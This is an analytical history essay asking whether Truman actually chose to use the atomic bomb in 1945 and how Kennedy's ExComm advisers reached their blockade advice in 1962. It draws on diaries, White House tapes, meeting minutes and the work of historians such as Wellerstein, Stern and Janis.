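Truman had a real choice on 28 May, when Grew, the acting secretary of state, asked him to tell the Japanese that they could keep their emperor. By Grew's account, Truman said he had been thinking along the same lines and told him to clear the idea with Stimson, Marshall and the navy secretary, James Forrestal. They met the next day and put off the decision. Stimson was inclined to agree with Grew, but he wrote in his diary that the bomb would govern the whole situation and that he could not discuss it in front of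 some of those present. Malloy argues that the delay separated diplomacy from the use of the bomb at a crucial moment. In the following weeks American leaders made important decisions about the bomb and the invasion without settling the least they would accept as victory. Truman could have insisted on an answer, but he had handed the question to his advisers.

When Stimson brought Truman the Interim Committee's recommendation on 6 June, they first discussed the dispute over French troops in Italy and then what to tell the Soviets. At the end, Stimson said he was worried about the bombing of Japanese cities, partly because it could hurt America's reputation and partly because it might leave no suitable target for the new weapon. According to Stimson's diary, Truman laughed and said he understood. If Truman approved anything at this meeting, it is hard to say exactly what.

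He behaved very differently on 18 June, when the subject was the invasion. Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House on Monday, June 18* (1945) begins with Truman explaining that he had called the meeting to inform himself about the campaign. He had wanted to know how many casualties an invasion of Kyushu would bring. Marshall told him that the assault would take 766,700 troops against about 350,000 Japanese, and that losses in the first thirty days should not exceed the 31,000 on Luzon, in the Philippines. Truman asked whether the Japanese could reinforce the island and whether an invasion by white men would unite the country against them. He asked the others for their opinions and checked that the chiefs of staff were unanimous after considering the alternatives. Then he approved the Kyushu landing and put off deciding on the next step.

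Here Truman came much closer to making a choice. Others had drawn up the plan, but he knew what it was, asked about the likely losses and kept the next decision for himself. There is no record of a comparable meeting about the bomb.

### Kyoto and the strike order

Truman's one documented intervention over targets was to approve Stimson's decision to exclude Kyoto. The military planners still wanted to bomb the city. On 21 July Harrison wrote to Stimson from Washington that they "definitely favor your pet city" and wanted to be free to make it their first choice (*Department of the Army Files*). Stimson replied by asking for the names of the targets, "always excluding the particular place against which I have decided", and added that the highest authority, Truman, had confirmed his decision. On 23 July Harrison sent the planners' new order of preference: Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata.

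On 24 July, Stimson again gave Truman his reasons for sparing Kyoto. He said that destroying it might make the Japanese so bitter that they could never be friends of the United States and would turn to the Russians instead. Stimson wrote in his diary that Truman agreed with the utmost emphasis. Truman described the conversation differently in his own diary entry for the next day. He wrote that he had told Stimson to aim the weapon at military targets and servicemen, "not women and children", and that they would not drop it on the old capital (Kyoto) or the new one (Tokyo). He also wrote that the target would be "a purely military one", but every city on the list was full of civilians.

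Truman was better informed about the timing. On 23 July Harrison cabled from Washington, in code, that the bomb would almost certainly be ready before 10 August unless there was a setback, and Truman put the same date in his diary. He took the bombing for granted and planned his diplomacy around it. When Stimson showed him a telegram with the expected dates of the bombs, Truman was delighted, because he now knew when to issue the warning to Japan that became the Potsdam Declaration.

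Burr thinks the strike order came about because senior air force commanders did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attacks on cities without formal authority from Marshall, who was also at Potsdam. On 22 July Marshall asked General Thomas Handy, his deputy in Washington, for a draft. Groves, who was in charge of the bomb project, wrote it. On 25 July Marshall cabled that Stimson had approved the text, and Handy signed it and sent it to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces. It told Spaatz to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the crew could see the target. He was to drop further bombs on the listed cities as soon as the project's staff had them ready, without needing a new order.

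Truman did not sign this order or any other order to use the bomb, but Malloy thinks someone almost certainly discussed this one with him before Stimson approved it. Wellerstein disagrees. He told William Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had seen no contemporary evidence that Truman even saw the order, and that Stimson and Marshall would not necessarily have thought Truman wanted or needed to see it. Groves said in an interview around 1963 that people who did not know the project imagined a formal paper from the president naming a place and a date, but "that is not the way it was done".

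One note in Truman's handwriting looks like an order to drop the bomb, and some people have taken it as one. On 30 July Stimson cabled for his approval of a revised statement, and Truman wrote on the back of the message, "Release when ready but not sooner than August 2." Prologue Magazine's *Release When Ready* (2005) explains that he was releasing a press statement about an attack that had not yet happened. The article still calls the note an implied final approval of the bombing. That is fair if it means that Truman knew the attack was days away and let it go ahead, but Stimson had asked him only about the announcement.

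### A choice, an assumption or a decision not to override

Both defenders and critics of the bombings have often written as if Truman simply decided. American Heritage's *The Biggest Decision*, a defence from the time of the Smithsonian's dispute over exhibiting the bomber *Enola Gay*, argues from his duty as commander in chief to the men under him. Peter Kuznick, a critic, writes that warnings of an arms race reached Truman's closest advisers, if not Truman himself, and that Truman authorised the bombs anyway. Both the defence and the criticism depend on Truman having made a choice.

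The historians Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue, in Burr's summary, that Truman made "a real decision" when he chose "between various forms of diplomacy and warfare". Alperovitz relies heavily on evidence that Japan was looking for a way out of the war. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's messages, which showed in mid-July that the emperor wanted Soviet help in ending it. Alperovitz argues that Truman's circle knew softer terms and a Soviet declaration of war would probably be enough to bring about surrender, and that they turned to the bomb with the Soviet Union in mind. He also cites a diary entry by the former ambassador Joseph Davies, which records Truman saying on 21 May that he wanted to delay meeting Stalin until July, when the bomb would have been tested. The historian Robert Maddox denies that the date had anything to do with intimidating Stalin, and Alperovitz himself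 acknowledges that Davies left more than one version of his entries.

Sherwin puts more weight on how Truman's circle expected a wartime attack to affect the Russians. He also argues, with Barton Bernstein, that Washington could have avoided the attack on Nagasaki if it had kept tight control of the bomb instead of delegating its delivery to Groves.

The best evidence that Truman made decisions himself concerns the terms of surrender. The draft declaration that reached him at Potsdam included a promise about the emperor. Byrnes was inclined to remove it, and on 24 July Stimson tried to save it. Truman heard both sides and decided not to restore the promise, though he assured Stimson that the United States could give it later through diplomatic channels. This decision may well have affected whether Japan surrendered before August. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa goes further, arguing that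 Truman needed a Japanese refusal to justify using the bomb. But Truman's choice of terms does not show that he ever considered whether to use the bomb.

In Bernstein's reading, Truman inherited from Roosevelt's administration the assumption that the United States would and should use the bomb, and he never questioned it. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, calls Truman's decision "a decision not to override previous plans to use the bomb". The two agree on nearly all the facts, but Norris's wording implies that Truman considered, at least briefly, that he could override the plans, which Bernstein's reading does not require.

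Redactions' *Meditations* takes a middle position that fits the documents from summer 1945 better than the story that Truman chose between bombing and invading. Truman hoped the bomb would end the war but could not know that it would, and planning for a November invasion continued. He received numbers, alternatives and a unanimous recommendation for the invasion, but there is no record of anyone giving him one casualty figure for using the bomb and another for not using it. Bernstein and Norris have the stronger argument about the bomb.

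### What Truman thought he had agreed to

Wellerstein's book *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) accepts most of this but argues that Truman did not understand the plans he was leaving alone. The argument starts with Kyoto. Stimson wanted to save the city and stressed how civilian it was compared with the military target of Hiroshima. On this account, Truman took the contrast literally, believing that he had chosen between a city and a military base and that sparing Kyoto had spared civilians in general. Wellerstein therefore reads Truman's diary entry of 25 July as sincere but mistaken.

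The papers officials gave him would not have corrected it. Wellerstein points out that a sample announcement named "Nagasaki Naval Base". The statement released after the attack called Hiroshima an important army base. Arthur Page, a vice-president of the telephone company AT&T and an old friend of Stimson's, had written most of it, and Truman changed nothing in the final version. Hiroshima did contain a base, but fewer than a tenth of the casualties were soldiers.

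The next step in the argument is that Truman learned the truth about Hiroshima on 8 August, when Stimson showed him an aerial photograph of the damage. According to Stimson's notes, Truman spoke that morning of the terrible responsibility on his shoulders. *A “purely military” target?* (Wellerstein, 2018) provides the most original evidence by tracing a radio address through five drafts. Truman wrote the first himself on the voyage home from Europe, and it hardly mentioned the bomb. The second described Hiroshima as "purely a military base", chosen because the Americans did not want to kill women, children and innocent civilians. In the version Truman gave on the evening of 9 August, "purely" was gone, and the wish to avoid killing civilians was qualified with "insofar as possible". Wellerstein infers that someone, probably Truman, had found out what Hiroshima was.

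The third part of the argument is that Nagasaki surprised Truman. Stimson had shown him a schedule with one bomb about 6 August and the next about 24 August, but it covered only bombs "of tested type", which meant the plutonium design. It left out the uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb. A reader who missed the qualification would have expected one bomb in early August and then a gap of more than two weeks. Marshall knew not to expect that gap, because Groves had written to him on 30 July that the uranium bomb's components were on Tinian and that parts of the next weapon were leaving San Francisco.

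On 9 August the crew could not bomb Kokura, their main target, so they flew on to Nagasaki, where the bomb killed at least 39,000 people immediately. No one in Washington had to authorise a second attack or chose the city that day. Wellerstein finds no sign that anyone told Truman in advance, and estimates that the mission was already under way when the president learned that Hiroshima was a city.

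Some summaries of the book overstate how little Truman knew. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* says that Truman likely did not understand that the United States would drop more atomic bombs. But the second draft of his radio address, which the speechwriters had probably finished before Nagasaki, already included a warning that more bombs would have to fall on Japanese war industries and that thousands of civilians would die. Truman may not have known that the next bomb was only days away, but he surely knew there would be more. The draft also suggests that he was prepared to kill civilians in a later attack if he could say that the first had tried to avoid it.

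### The order to stop

On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves (1945) reported to Marshall that his staff had gained four days in manufacturing the next plutonium bomb. They expected to ship the last components from New Mexico on 12 or 13 August and to have the bomb ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote by hand at the bottom of the memorandum: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President."

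That afternoon Truman told his cabinet he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible, and disliked the idea of killing "all those kids". Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, although he had been doing everything he could to get the next bomb ready.

Wellerstein regards this as Truman's first truly informed major decision about the bomb. It is certainly the first on record that fits the definition of choosing. Truman knew by then what the bomb did to a city, and on 10 August he reversed a standing order under which more bombs would be dropped unless he intervened. After that, none could be dropped unless he ordered it.

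His motives are harder to separate. Japan's first offer of surrender had arrived that same day, with a condition about the emperor's powers, and another bomb during the negotiations might have wrecked them. The halt also made no practical difference for a week, because there was no third bomb to drop. His horror did not rule out another attack. On 14 August, with the Japanese reply overdue, he told British visitors "sadly" that he now had no alternative but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo. Although he had taken control of the weapon, he may not have known that the next bomb was still days from being ready, according to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. The blog adds that bombing Tokyo would have been gratuitous, since fire raids had already destroyed the centre of the city.

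Truman had stopped the release of the weapon, but officers below him continued to prepare for its use. On 13 August General John Hull, a war planner, and one of Groves's colonels discussed by telephone whether to aim the next bombs at targets that would help an invasion, such as the defences near the landing beaches.

Truman kept the authority after the war. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, military leaders pressed him for access to atomic bombs. He refused, telling them that "this isn't a military weapon" and that it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. The weapons stayed with the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. During the Korean War he let the armed forces hold a small number but kept the sole right to order their use. Wellerstein thinks Truman wanted that power mainly to make sure nobody used the bomb again. The rule that only the president may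 order a nuclear attack therefore began, at least partly, as a reaction to a bombing that the president had not controlled.

### Arguing from a diary and from silence

Wellerstein is open about how much of his case is interpretation. He wrote in 2018 that the evidence from the drafts of the radio address was not conclusive at all, and in 2026 he told Thomas that some of these questions would probably never get a final answer. Other historians had already read the diary differently. Bernstein and Richard Frank, among others, argue that Truman's words about military objectives show either that he did not grasp the weapon's power or that he was deceiving himself about the targets.

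Self-deception is the more serious rival explanation, because it would have produced the same diary entry. It is also quite plausible. Four days before writing the entry, Truman had listened to Groves's long report on the force of the Trinity test. In the same entry in which he promised to spare women and children, he wondered whether the bomb was the fire destruction prophesied in the Bible. It is hard to believe both that a weapon may be that fire and that it will kill only soldiers and sailors, unless one would rather not think about it. On 6 June Stimson had also raised the killing of civilians with him, though mainly in connection with ordinary bombing.

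The drafts of the address are weaker evidence of Truman's beliefs than they appear. Truman did not usually keep a diary, and Wellerstein allows that he may have kept this one as raw material for a speech. If so, the phrase "purely military" in both the diary and the drafts is not two independent signs of what he believed, because he may have written it for the public and used it twice. The dates also weaken the evidence. The fifth draft borrows from a letter of 8 August, the day Truman saw the photograph, and still contains the word "purely". The final version, a day and a half after he saw the photograph, still called Hiroshima a military base. Ross says that Truman was not knowingly deceiving the public, but on Wellerstein's own dates it is hard to see how Truman could still have believed what he said.

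On 9 August Truman also wrote to Senator Richard Russell, who favoured harsher treatment of Japan, that he regretted the necessity of "wiping out whole populations" and would not do it until it was absolutely necessary. He seems not to have thought he had done it yet. But he had already seen an aerial photograph of Hiroshima, so either he had learned less from it than Wellerstein supposes or he was not being frank with Russell.

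Wellerstein complains, with some justification, that historians have filled gaps in the record with whatever seemed sensible afterwards. They assume, for example, that Truman must have seen the strike order because a president would. Treating a gap as proof that nothing happened is also risky, and how risky depends on who was involved. Stimson dictated his diary most nights and reported his talks with Truman in detail, including the president's moods. His papers contain no discussion of the strike order with Truman and no warning about civilian deaths at Hiroshima, which is some evidence that neither occurred. But Byrnes, who had sat on the Interim Committee, was with Truman at Potsdam and helped with the radio address. The two could have talked about workers' houses or a second bomb over any meal without leaving a record.

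The claim that nobody asked Truman whether to use the bomb is about as secure as a negative claim about 1945 can be. The bombing of Nagasaki probably came sooner than he expected. It is plausible that he believed Hiroshima was only a military base. That explains the change in his language after 8 August better than the theory that he was lying from the start, but not clearly better than the possibility that he partly knew it was a city.

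### Deciding without choosing

The political scientist Warner Schilling described a similar pattern in "How to Decide without Actually Choosing", an article about Truman's later decision on the hydrogen bomb. He argued that Truman, like most presidents, tried to make the smallest decision that would do, to keep as many alternatives as possible open. John Lauder, a former intelligence official, applies the idea to 1945 in *The Burden of the Bomb*, a review of Wellerstein's book. His key example is that Truman assented to the target list thinking he was reducing the harm to civilians.

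The phrase fits very well, but Schilling's reason for the habit, that small decisions keep alternatives open, fits only one of Truman's two plans that summer, the invasion of Japan. On 18 June he approved only the landing on Kyushu. Admiral Ernest King, the chief of naval operations, told him that preparations for the next stage had to begin now but that "they can always be stopped if desired", so this decision did keep the alternatives open. Agreeing to leave Kyoto off the list of targets for the atomic bomb was just as small a decision, but it did not keep alternatives open, because the strike order that followed needed nothing more from the president. He could still have cancelled the order, but he would have had to know what was coming and when, and the people who knew had no reason to consult him again.

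In his book, Wellerstein traces the bombings to "an accumulation of smaller decisions" and to nearly all the planners assuming that the United States would use the weapons (quoted in Horgan, *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will*, 2026). That can sound as if no one was responsible. *A Most Awful Responsibility* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026), an admiring response to the book, calls that thought terrifying but then questions it, because even if Truman was out of the loop, Stimson and Groves were not, and the main responsibility for Hiroshima can rest with them.

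Stimson's and Groves's part in the decision is much better documented than Truman's. Stimson struck out one city and approved the order to bomb any of four others. Groves drafted that order and pushed ahead with the next bomb until Marshall stopped him. These were choices about where, when and how to use the bomb. Malloy finds no evidence that any senior American official, including Stimson and Groves, ever considered whether to use it at all.

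## How Kennedy's ExComm reached its advice

In October 1962, by contrast, Kennedy's advisers argued for most of a week over whether to attack Cuba. Anyone can now listen to a good part of the debate, because Kennedy was secretly recording in the Cabinet Room. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, point out that no one else there knew, except possibly his brother Robert. Nobody really knows why he did it, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *How Kennedy Stepped Back From The Brink Of War* (2012).

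The tapes are the best evidence of how the group's view formed, but they miss some of the most important days. The advisers met without a recorder at the State Department on 19 October, and only minutes survive from the next day's meeting, where Kennedy chose the blockade. Listeners also disagree about what was said. The foreword to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) calls all written transcripts "imperfect abstracts of spoken conversation". In History News Network's *When John Kennedy Stood Alone and Saved Us from Catastrophe*, the historian Sheldon Stern notes that he found serious errors in the transcripts published in 1997 and 2001. For 27 October, Welch and Blight relied on a transcript by McGeorge Bundy, who was one of the speakers.

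### The first day

The advisers first met late on the morning of 16 October. Rusk, the secretary of state, said the United States could either strike quickly or alert its allies and Khrushchev and build up the crisis until the other side gave way. McNamara, the secretary of defense, then set two conditions for any air strike. It had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, because nobody could promise to destroy them all before any were launched. It also had to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear stores, and such a strike might kill two or three thousand Cubans.

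Kennedy summed up the choices as a strike on the missile sites, a wider strike, and a wider strike with a blockade. His brother, the attorney general, added invasion. Near the end Kennedy said, "We're certainly going to do number one", meaning the strike on the missile sites, and left open only how much more to hit. Bundy asked whether Kennedy had definitely decided against a political approach, and someone, probably General Taylor, replied that they would develop both (John F. Kennedy Library, *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*). If Kennedy had had to decide that afternoon, he would very probably have ordered an attack.

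When the group met again at 6.30 p.m., McNamara proposed a blockade as a separate course of action. By the end of the evening it had five options.

| Option on 16 October | Who leaned towards it | Main objection that day |
|---|---|---|
| Air strike on the missiles only | Kennedy and Bundy | The Joint Chiefs of Staff: it would leave Cuban aircraft able to hit back |
| Wide air strike | Taylor and the other Chiefs | McNamara: it would take hundreds of sorties and could set off a Cuban uprising that forced an invasion |
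| Invasion | Robert Kennedy | Taylor: it would tie down forces that might be needed over Berlin |
| Blockade with open surveillance | McNamara, who called it imperfect | Robert Kennedy: the Navy would have to sink Russian ships |
| Diplomacy first | Adlai Stevenson, ambassador to the United Nations, in private talk with Kennedy | McNamara: it would rule out military action later |

Treasury Secretary Dillon and Vice President Johnson also wanted to destroy the missiles, though neither said clearly how wide the attack should be. Rusk did not choose between his two courses.

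The Chiefs would rather have done nothing than launch a limited strike. Kennedy thought a limited strike was much easier to defend politically, and told Taylor, "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one". *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, also records that McNamara had asked the Chiefs how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. They had answered "substantially", but his own view was "not at all".

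That might have led to a sixth option, leaving the missiles where they were. Kennedy came close to suggesting it when he remarked, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." But after his public warning in September, he thought doing nothing would only increase the risks, and nobody took up the idea.

Kennedy was not yet thinking about a trade. That morning he had asked how many weapons the United States had in Turkey, and someone had said about fifteen Jupiter missiles. In the evening he still compared Khrushchev's move to the United States suddenly putting such missiles in Turkey, which he said would be "goddamn dangerous", and Bundy replied, "Well, we did, Mr. President."

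The group discussed the blockade in detail only after Kennedy had left the room, with the recorder still running. McNamara told Bundy, Under Secretary of State George Ball and a few others that he saw no military problem in Cuba. He called it "primarily a domestic political problem", because the president had promised to act. He therefore suggested that the Navy could search every ship, aircraft could watch the island constantly, and Kennedy could threaten the Soviet Union with a full nuclear strike if the missiles ever looked ready for launch. McNamara admitted that this did not sound very acceptable, but said of the alternatives, "wait until you work on the others."

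### From a strike to a quarantine

Two arguments weakened the case for the limited strike, which Kennedy had liked best. The Chiefs insisted that a strike had to be wide to be safe, and McNamara argued that a wide strike would probably end in an invasion. By 18 October McNamara was telling Kennedy that nothing short of a full invasion was practicable military action. Kennedy answered that the European allies thought Americans "slightly demented" about Cuba and would regard an invasion as a mad act. By insisting on a wide strike, the Chiefs may therefore have made a blockade more likely.

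The same day, Robert Kennedy asked what the United States would do if the Soviets answered an attack on Cuba by taking Berlin. Taylor said it would go to general war. The president asked whether he meant a nuclear exchange, and Taylor said, "Guess you have to". The president said the real question was which action would make a nuclear exchange, "the final failure", less likely. Stern quotes this conversation in an article for History News Network. Late that night, alone in the Oval Office, the president dictated a note saying that opinion had moved during the day from a strike towards a blockade.

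*The Presidential Recordings John F. Kennedy* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) shows that on the morning of 19 October the Joint Chiefs still wanted a massive strike without warning and agreed to press for it, though they were divided over invasion. When they met Kennedy, the air force chief, Curtis LeMay, told him a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Kennedy replied that the Soviet Union could kill 80 to 100 million people in American cities. After the meeting he left to campaign in the Midwest.

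The advisers met without Kennedy at the State Department that day. Leonard Meeker, a department lawyer, took the minutes, which appear in Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Someone recalled that the previous night's meeting with the president had tentatively decided on a blockade. Taylor objected that he had not agreed to it. Bundy said that after a sleepless night he doubted the group was serving the president well by recommending only a blockade, because it would not remove the missiles. He now favoured an air strike, and mentioned that he had talked to Kennedy that morning. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, agreed, as did Dillon, McCone of the CIA and Taylor. McNamara preferred the blockade, and Ball was wavering.

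Robert Kennedy said "with a grin" that he too had talked to the president, and more recently. He thought an air strike would be very difficult for his brother because of the memory of Pearl Harbor. A strike would kill thousands of Cubans without warning, and many Russians too. He wanted to act, but in a way that left the Soviets room to pull back. Three days earlier he had favored an invasion. The CIA's deputy director, Marshall Carter, had already said on the first evening that an attack like Pearl Harbor frightened him, but the comparison probably carried more weight from the president's brother.

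By about one o'clock they were deadlocked, and Rusk proposed that they stop trying to agree. He said the president would decide, and their duty was to give him fully worked-out alternatives. Alexis Johnson, Rusk's deputy under secretary, took one group away to write the case for a blockade. Bundy took Dillon, Acheson and Taylor to write the case for an air strike. At four o'clock the two groups met again and criticised each other's papers. They spent about two hours on the blockade and little more than half an hour on the air strike, so the plans did not get equal treatment. But the blockade's supporters had to answer objections and change their plan.

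That afternoon, people came together around the argument that Kennedy could start with a blockade and still order an air strike if it failed. Robert Kennedy noticed the change and firmly backed the blockade as a first step. Taylor had said that morning that a blockade meant giving up the air strike, because the missiles would be ready within days. McNamara had insisted on 16 October that any strike come before the missiles were ready and had called a later one too dangerous, but the compromise allowed for a later one.

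Kennedy came back on Saturday 20 October and read both papers. According to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council*, he learned that sixteen missiles were already operational and could be fired about eighteen hours after an order. McNamara argued for a blockade followed by negotiation, and said the United States would have to be ready to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy. He admitted that this would be slow and cause serious political trouble at home. He argued against the air strike, saying it would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best and 800 sorties would kill several thousand Russians.

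Robert Kennedy listed the strike paper's supporters as Bundy, Taylor, the Chiefs and, with minor variations, Dillon and McCone. But by then, Dillon and McCone were talking about a blockade with a 72-hour limit before any attack. Rusk, Stevenson, Deputy Defense Secretary Gilpatric and Thompson, the former ambassador in Moscow, all wanted to begin with a blockade. Stevenson also wanted to offer the Soviets that the United States would give up its base at Guantanamo. President Kennedy sharply refused, but he was open to discussing the missiles in Turkey, though only later.

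Kennedy said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade, and told the military to prepare an air strike on only the missiles within three days. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20* records a report that day from a Pentagon officer who had been at the State Department. He said officials were considering two versions of the blockade, one leading to an air strike after three days and the other to negotiations. Kennedy's decision did not settle which version he had adopted, so people who disagreed about what should follow the blockade could still support it. It left the harder choice, between an air strike and negotiations, for the following week.

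### Saturday 27 October

On Friday 26 October a long, rambling letter arrived, almost certainly written by Khrushchev himself. He suggested that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet military specialists would no longer be needed there. A Soviet embassy official put a clearer version of the offer to an American television reporter. A second letter, which demanded the removal of the Jupiters, came the next morning. Khrushchev had made this one public, and it looked like the work of a committee.

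ExComm spent most of the day discussing how to answer this. Kennedy said repeatedly that the exchange would look perfectly fair to most people. The Jupiters were obsolete, and he doubted that Khrushchev would drop a demand he had made in public. He also asked his advisers to imagine the situation a few days later. If the United States refused, it might have to invade Cuba, "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey". The Soviets might then seize Berlin, and the allies who now wanted him to stand firm would wish he had accepted because, as he put it, "we all know how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow".

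His advisers also had serious reasons to oppose the missile trade. Turkey was an ally, its government rejected the exchange that same day, and other NATO members might conclude that Washington would bargain away their defence to solve a problem in the Caribbean. Raymond Garthoff of the State Department wrote that the Jupiters had no great military importance, but neither did Berlin, and both were symbols of the American commitment. Robert Kennedy did not want to look weak over Turkey. McNamara also resisted the trade, according to Stern, though a week earlier he had said the United States would have to give up at least those missiles.

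In the afternoon the group heard that a missile had brought down Major Anderson's U-2. Several members later remembered this as a turning point. Robert Kennedy wrote of a noose tightening on mankind, and Dillon recalled that it "added enormously to the pressure to act". But Welch and Blight found only several minutes of discussion about it on the tape. The advisers discussed whether to announce the loss, whether to attack the battery responsible, and whether to attack all of Cuba's air defences. McNamara proposed destroying the site the next day, then said they could forget the U-2 for the moment. President Kennedy put off any retaliation and returned the discussion to Turkey.

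The advisers eventually agreed to accept the offer in Khrushchev's first letter and ignore the second. This became known as the Trollope ploy, after Anthony Trollope's heroines, who tend to treat an ambiguous gesture as a marriage proposal. Robert Kennedy later took credit for the idea, but Bundy and the assistant secretary Edwin Martin had raised it before him. The president agreed only after Thompson argued that Khrushchev might settle without a deal on the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy took the reply to the Soviet ambassador that evening, along with a private assurance about the Jupiters that most of the ExComm did not know about.

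At nine o'clock that night, nobody in the Cabinet Room could be confident the ploy would work. Kennedy read aloud a message from General Norstad, NATO's commander, about the trouble any missile trade would cause the alliance, according to the Office of the Historian's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27*. He approved McNamara's request to call up air reservists. McNamara also wanted ships to carry an invasion force, but Kennedy asked him to wait because they were trying to get a settlement. Robert Kennedy wrote that "if we go in we go in hard" in a note that Stern dates to this meeting.

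### Groupthink, restraint and silence

The psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close group care more about agreeing with one another, or with their leader, than about testing their proposals. They dismiss doubts too early and do not examine the alternatives properly. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he cited the missile crisis as a case where a group avoided this. Janis thought Kennedy had organised the discussion so that his advisers had to examine each option and the objections to it, and had stayed away from some meetings so that they would speak freely.

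Janis relied on memoirs and other published accounts because the tapes were still secret. Later evidence has contradicted some of what he used. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir, *Thirteen Days*, that his brother missed meetings on purpose. Stern, in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the president attended every session except when he was away campaigning, on 17 October and from the 19th to the 20th. He went campaigning to keep up appearances, not to free his advisers from his influence. They were not entirely free of it even while he was away, since on the 19th both Bundy and Robert Kennedy began by mentioning that they had just talked to him.

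Janis's best evidence is still the minutes of that day. People disagreed openly, wrote rival papers and attacked each other's plans, and several changed their minds. Welch and Blight think the tape of 27 October also supports Janis, but they note a possible exception. Dillon, Taylor and Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, all remembered favouring force that day, but they said little on the tape. Either their memories were wrong or they had held back in front of a president whose view was clear. Lyndon Johnson was silent while Kennedy was in the room and talked freely when Kennedy left. A group can avoid groupthink early on and still suffer from it once the leader has made up his mind, even if he is right.

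Stern's much simpler explanation is that Kennedy kept refusing to escalate. Stern had expected to hear a tough Cold Warrior when he listened to the tapes at the Kennedy Library in the early 1980s. Instead, he heard Kennedy turn down proposals to mine the waters around Cuba, extend the quarantine to aircraft, arm reconnaissance planes, and immediately attack the anti-aircraft missile sites if a U-2 was lost. Stern concludes that Kennedy often stood virtually alone against warlike advice from the ExComm, the Chiefs and Congress. He also gives some credit to Khrushchev and to luck.

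Kennedy was probably not speaking for posterity, although some caution is warranted because he knew about the recorder and most of the others did not. If he had been, he would hardly have announced on the first morning that he was certainly going to bomb, or forgotten that there were American missiles in Turkey. On 27 October he also argued for a bargain that would have done him great political harm if his words had leaked.

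The tapes support Stern well for that last Saturday and less well for the first week. On 16 October Kennedy wanted a strike as much as most of his advisers did, and McNamara was the one who pressed for an alternative. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Stern denies that McNamara became the blockade's strongest advocate and says he kept calling for a full invasion. But McNamara opposed the air strike on both 19 and 20 October, and on the 20th he presented the case for a blockade to the president. Stern also describes Robert Kennedy as a hawk from beginning to end, but Robert Kennedy helped win support for the blockade on the 19th. Neither day's meeting was taped, and Stern's account of the two men relies heavily on the tapes.

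Even on the 27th, Kennedy was not entirely alone. Almost everyone opposed a public trade, but most of the advisers wanted a different diplomatic answer, not the bombing of Cuba. McNamara and Dillon later remembered a clear majority for military action, and Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen remembered a "rancorous" meeting, but Welch and Blight found no raised voices and few remarks that showed any enthusiasm for a major attack. Kennedy disagreed with his advisers about what would happen if their diplomatic answer failed, and he worried more than they did that a refusal would lead to war.

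The sociologist David Gibson took a third approach in *Talk at the Brink* (2012). He studied the recordings as conversation, looking at who spoke next, who interrupted, and which remarks the others picked up or let drop. In his account, the blockade became acceptable partly because the advisers stopped spelling out the danger that, if it failed, they would have to attack missiles that were by then ready to fire. They had raised this danger early in the week, but it faded from the discussion as support for the blockade grew.

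The transcript of 16 October shows how easily a group can lose track of a question. That evening McNamara said he didn't "know quite what kind of a world we live in" after an air strike, and asked how they would stop. Ball agreed that this mattered, but Taylor returned to the Chiefs' dislike of a limited strike, and the others followed him onto that subject. A little later McNamara said again that nobody had thought the consequences through, and Kennedy responded by asking why Khrushchev had sent the missiles. Nobody was trying to silence McNamara, but the others had different things to say, and they didn't take up his question until Kennedy had left the room. Here the group was neglecting the consequences of an air strike, so its habit of dropping questions did not always favour the blockade.

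Gibson's account also fits the compromise of 19 October, which depended on a later air strike that McNamara had earlier ruled out. The danger of such a strike still came up on the 20th, when Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become operational during a blockade and Rusk asked Taylor whether they dared to attack missiles that could already fire. Taylor answered that leaving them in place was riskier, and according to the minutes the discussion then moved on. Minutes leave out the interruptions and half-finished sentences that Gibson's method relies on, so his explanation is hardest to check for the two days when the group settled on the blockade.

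Gibson and Janis can both be partly right. The advisers examined the air strike thoroughly enough to find its faults, and they questioned the blockade less once they wanted to agree on it. This may have been fortunate. If they had insisted on knowing how the blockade would remove the missiles, they would have found no good answer on 20 October, and some might have gone back to the air strike, which was at least expected to destroy most of the missiles.

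### The procedure and the man in the chair

In April 1961, less than three months after taking office, Kennedy had allowed a force of CIA-trained Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs. Castro's army defeated them within three days. Kennedy had inherited the plan from the Eisenhower administration, much as Truman had inherited the bomb. The officials who had prepared the plan were also the main judges of whether it would work. Kennedy had doubts and responded by making the operation smaller and easier to deny, without seriously considering calling it off. Janis made the decision one of his chief examples of groupthink.

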